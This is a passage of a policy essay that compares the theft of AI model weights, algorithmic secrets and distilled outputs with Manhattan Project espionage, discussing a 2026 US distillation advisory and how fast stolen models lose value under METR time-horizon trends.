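AI companies also know which threats to prepare for, because their security chiefs can study the Manhattan Project's mistakes. Its security officers concentrated on German agents, careless talk and American Communists, and trusted the British to vet their own scientists. OpenAI is also less likely to repeat the wartime quarrel between the Army and the FBI, because its security chief spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and a former head of the NSA sits on its board.

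These advantages are greatest for the weights, which exist only as files on machines the company can monitor, and much smaller for algorithmic secrets. A researcher who understands a new training method can write it down at home from memory, as Fuchs could with the plutonium bomb, and leave nothing in the company's logs.

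## How stealing an AI model differs from stealing a weapon design

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, and the Soviets needed four years and a vast industrial effort to turn it into a bomb. A thief who copies a company's model weights gets a finished AI model and could run it within days. The other things worth stealing from an AI company are more like the design Fuchs supplied.

| What the thief gets | What it allows at once | What the thief still needs | Nearest weapons case |
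|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Running the model at full ability | Chips to run many copies, and skill to improve it | A captured B-29, if the Soviets could have duplicated it |
| Algorithmic secrets | Skipping failed experiments | Chips, data and engineers to train a model | The implosion design |
| Know-how held by staff | Better choices about what to try | The people themselves | The return of Khan to Pakistan and Qian to China |
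| Model outputs | Examples for training another model | A model to train, and continued access | Analysis of fallout from a rival's test |

### Running a stolen model

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had to measure every part and then learn to make it, whereas a computer can duplicate a file of model weights exactly. The thief doesn't have to know how the developer chose the training data or why one method worked better than another, because the weights already reflect those choices. A lack of tacit knowledge, which slowed British and Soviet bomb makers, is therefore much less of an obstacle. The thief also needs the software that runs the model, but an intruder who reached the weights could probably take that too.

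Computing power is the main limit on what a thief can do with a stolen model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the model. That may be plenty for finding flaws in an enemy's software, but far too few to do the work of a large labor force. Still, this shortage is less severe than the one that delayed the Soviet bomb, because any large state already has some AI chips, while Stalin's scientists had no plutonium metal until April 1949.

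A thief can also retrain the stolen model, for example to remove its safeguards against misuse, at far less cost than training a new one from scratch. Building a better successor is harder, because the weights contain no record of how the developer made them.

### Whether scale makes theft less important

The 2021 essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argued that the importance of AI spying depends on where progress comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms society if developers make their models large enough. If so, developers who are behind mainly lack hardware and the will to pay for it, and a stolen algorithm would not help them much. In that case, the essay argued, AI would probably have no equivalent of the implosion bomb design. If progress depends instead on a few abstract insights, spying could matter a great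 deal, because an insight is easy to pass on.

According to the essay, a spy could still usefully report how a company prepares its data or assembles its computing power, even if scale drives progress. A large theft could also convey engineering detail, as the 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project did. The essay quotes a warning from Gwern Branwen, a writer who supports the scaling hypothesis: "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

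As evidence that scale matters, Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on computing, and that the computing used to train a model has a correlation of over 95 percent with its performance on standard tests. But newer models generally use better methods as well as more computing, so the correlation doesn't show how much each contributed.

Recent progress suggests that methods matter too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that the length of task models could handle was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth once reinforcement learning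 took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The general idea of reinforcement learning is public, but companies keep many details of how they make it work secret.

Anthropic evidently thinks its unpublished information is worth protecting. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company may have other reasons for secrecy, but this one fits a business in which methods still give an advantage.

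The essay's argument is sound for ideas, but it leaves out the weights, which become more valuable as scale matters more. The more computing a developer uses for training, the more a thief saves by copying the result. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and a spy could steal plans for the plants but could not take useful amounts of what they produced. A thief who copies weights gets the finished product, as if a spy had been able to duplicate Oak Ridge's enriched uranium.

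### What researchers know

An experienced researcher also has what the essay calls "taste", a sense of which problems are worth working on. The essay quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of an academic adviser who judges a proposed problem in a split second. Taste is hard to write down, so a spy can't easily steal it. The essay considers moving people instead, but notes that Moscow's distrust limited what it got from George Koval and Oscar Seborer after they left the United States. A rival company can offer a researcher a job, which is legal and probably works better.

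A stolen model might supply some of the missing judgment if it were good enough at research, but so far models seem much weaker at research than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A thief who had the weights of an excellent model but lacked good researchers would still have trouble deciding what to try next.

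### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires no break-in, since a company can collect a rival model's answers by using it. Weapons scientists similarly studied the fallout from foreign tests, but fallout gave only hints about how a bomb worked, whereas a model's answers are direct examples of the skill the company wants to copy.

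On 8 September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, since at least late 2024. They allegedly got around regional restrictions through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

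Anthropic had already published its own figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's counts for four of the companies. The counts are minimums, cover different periods, and come from the company that says it was wronged.

| Company | What it allegedly gained, according to the advisory | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
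|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Training data and reasoning for its R1 and V3 models | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering and mathematics; data for Kimi K2 and K3 | 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Software engineering and customer service dialogue for Qwen | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 | 13 million |
| StepFun | Coding and the ability to act as an agent, for Step 4 | No figure |
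| Z.AI | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data | No figure |

The agencies say that distillation gave the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but their summary of the gains includes no figures for either. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. In April the White House had also said that Chinese firms were getting American capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

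Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The data may have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the agencies may have described separate campaigns as one.

The advisory also says that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks because of the June export order. Distillers can move fast. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Fable 5 could have helped with the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 without it.

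The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. SCSP's own chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 50 tests, gives reason to doubt this. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, soon after the alleged campaigns began. By November 2025, after about a year of alleged distillation, the lead had grown to about 9 points. SCSP recognizes that Chinese engineers made real advances and that test scores cannot separate those from the effects of distillation.

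Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. In *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Chan (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run *Global Times* that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

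The ministry had used both defenses in July, when American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, shows that the ministry denied any Chinese distillation of American models while arguing that both countries widely use distillation. The second defense is partly reasonable, because the advisory itself calls distillation a legitimate technique, but it does not answer the charge that the companies used false accounts and hidden routes to get data without permission.

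The agencies suspect that the Chinese government knew about the practice. CyberScoop, citing the agencies, describes it as something Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. It would therefore differ from Soviet atomic espionage, in which Moscow chose targets and ran the couriers.

The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful for training. Lavrentiy Beria suspected that Soviet spies were being fed disinformation, and the Soviets guarded against this by comparing two spies' reports. A distiller can similarly compare answers from several companies' models. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already have elaborate systems for detecting such alterations.

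A company that only copied another model's answers would have trouble overtaking that model, but a company can also use distilled data as a starting point and then improve its model by its own methods, much as Chinese aircraft designers went from copying to building new types. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not account for this possibility when he said that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

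### How long a stolen model stays useful

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If a thief copies the leading model today and never improves it, the gap after t months is:

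leader's time horizon ÷ stolen model's time horizon = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

After a year, the gap in task length would be a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10. The thief's model could handle one-day tasks when the leader's newest model could handle ten-day tasks.

A stolen model can still help the thief after the leader has moved ahead, and how long it helps depends on how soon the thief could have trained an equally good one. A rival that was six months behind and progressing at the leader's pace would have had its own after six months. A state that could not have trained such a model would benefit for much longer. Libya could not get its centrifuges working, but a country with few AI researchers could still run a stolen model on a modest number of chips.

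The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. A 10 percent error would put the stolen model between 8 and 13 times behind after a year. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

It is harder to say what "ten times behind" means in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software and have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Most real jobs are messier, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,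 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

If Naam (2026) is right, stolen models would lose value more slowly than forecasts based on METR's measure suggest, because a year-old model would lag much less in an actual office or laboratory. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared those forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast.

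A more serious problem is the assumption that the thief never improves the model. The thief can use the stolen model for AI research, whereas no stolen bomb design ever helped to invent the next one in this way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

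The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the thief, starting from the stolen model, would need 7.2 months (an invented figure) to double its time horizon without AI help, twice as long as the leader.

| What the thief does with the stolen model | Thief's doubling time | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only runs it | No improvement | 10 times |
| Improves it without its help | 7.2 months | 3.2 times |
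| Uses it to do research 1.5 times as fast | 4.8 months | 1.8 times |
| Uses it to do research twice as fast | 3.6 months | None |

The last row is probably too generous to the thief. Anthropic has its own researchers and many chips, while a thief with fewer chips would have to divide them between running the stolen model and training new ones. The leader may also speed up. Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the leader's doubling time fell to 1.8 months, an unimproved copy would be about 100 times behind after a year instead of 10.

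A stolen model keeps its abilities even after the leader builds better models. If it can break into a certain kind of computer system, it can keep doing so until somebody fixes the flaw it exploits.

### Whether a company can keep out a superpower

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI developers could secure their work against a superpower. They want information security mainly to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To spy on most companies' projects, they write, "all that is necessary is a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit", a way into a workplace chat program or phone through a flaw its maker does not know about. They see some benefit in such spying because they expect states to sabotage any project that might give a rival lasting dominance, and think the standoff would be more stable if each side could see what the other was building.

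The example supports only part of the claim. Spies may learn plans and algorithmic secrets from chat messages and phones, but a company can keep its weights on separate, better guarded machines. The paper ranks spying on a developer's communications as the mildest action against a rival's project, and stealing weights as the next mildest.

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence for their view. It had wartime powers that no company has, yet the Soviet Union still got the bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Neither spy knew about the other, so Los Alamos could have caught either one and still lost the secret. AI companies are more exposed than Los Alamos was because they have to sell access to their models and, according to security reviews reported in December 2026, cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

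Soviet intelligence failed to recruit the leading scientists it chose and relied on Communists who offered to help. States today may have no comparable source of volunteers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the Soviet Union's following among educated people abroad unusual, and expects AI spies to be motivated more by nationalism, money, or a belief that software should be open to everyone. Those motives could still produce a spy like Klaus Fuchs, but companies can try to limit what any one employee can copy, and no employee can memorize a file of weights.

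The hydrogen bomb is better evidence against the claim. Soviet intelligence had succeeded at Los Alamos and had every reason to keep trying, yet Soviet designers seem to have worked out the two-stage principle on their own, about three years after the Americans. That was a short delay for a weapon that stayed in service for decades. At METR's current rate, three years would bring ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000. If a company delayed a superpower's theft of a model by even one year, the stolen model would already be far behind the company's best.

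That reasoning assumes a single theft. Su Bin's partners had access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone noticed. An intruder who stayed that long inside an AI company could copy each new model as soon as the company finished training it.
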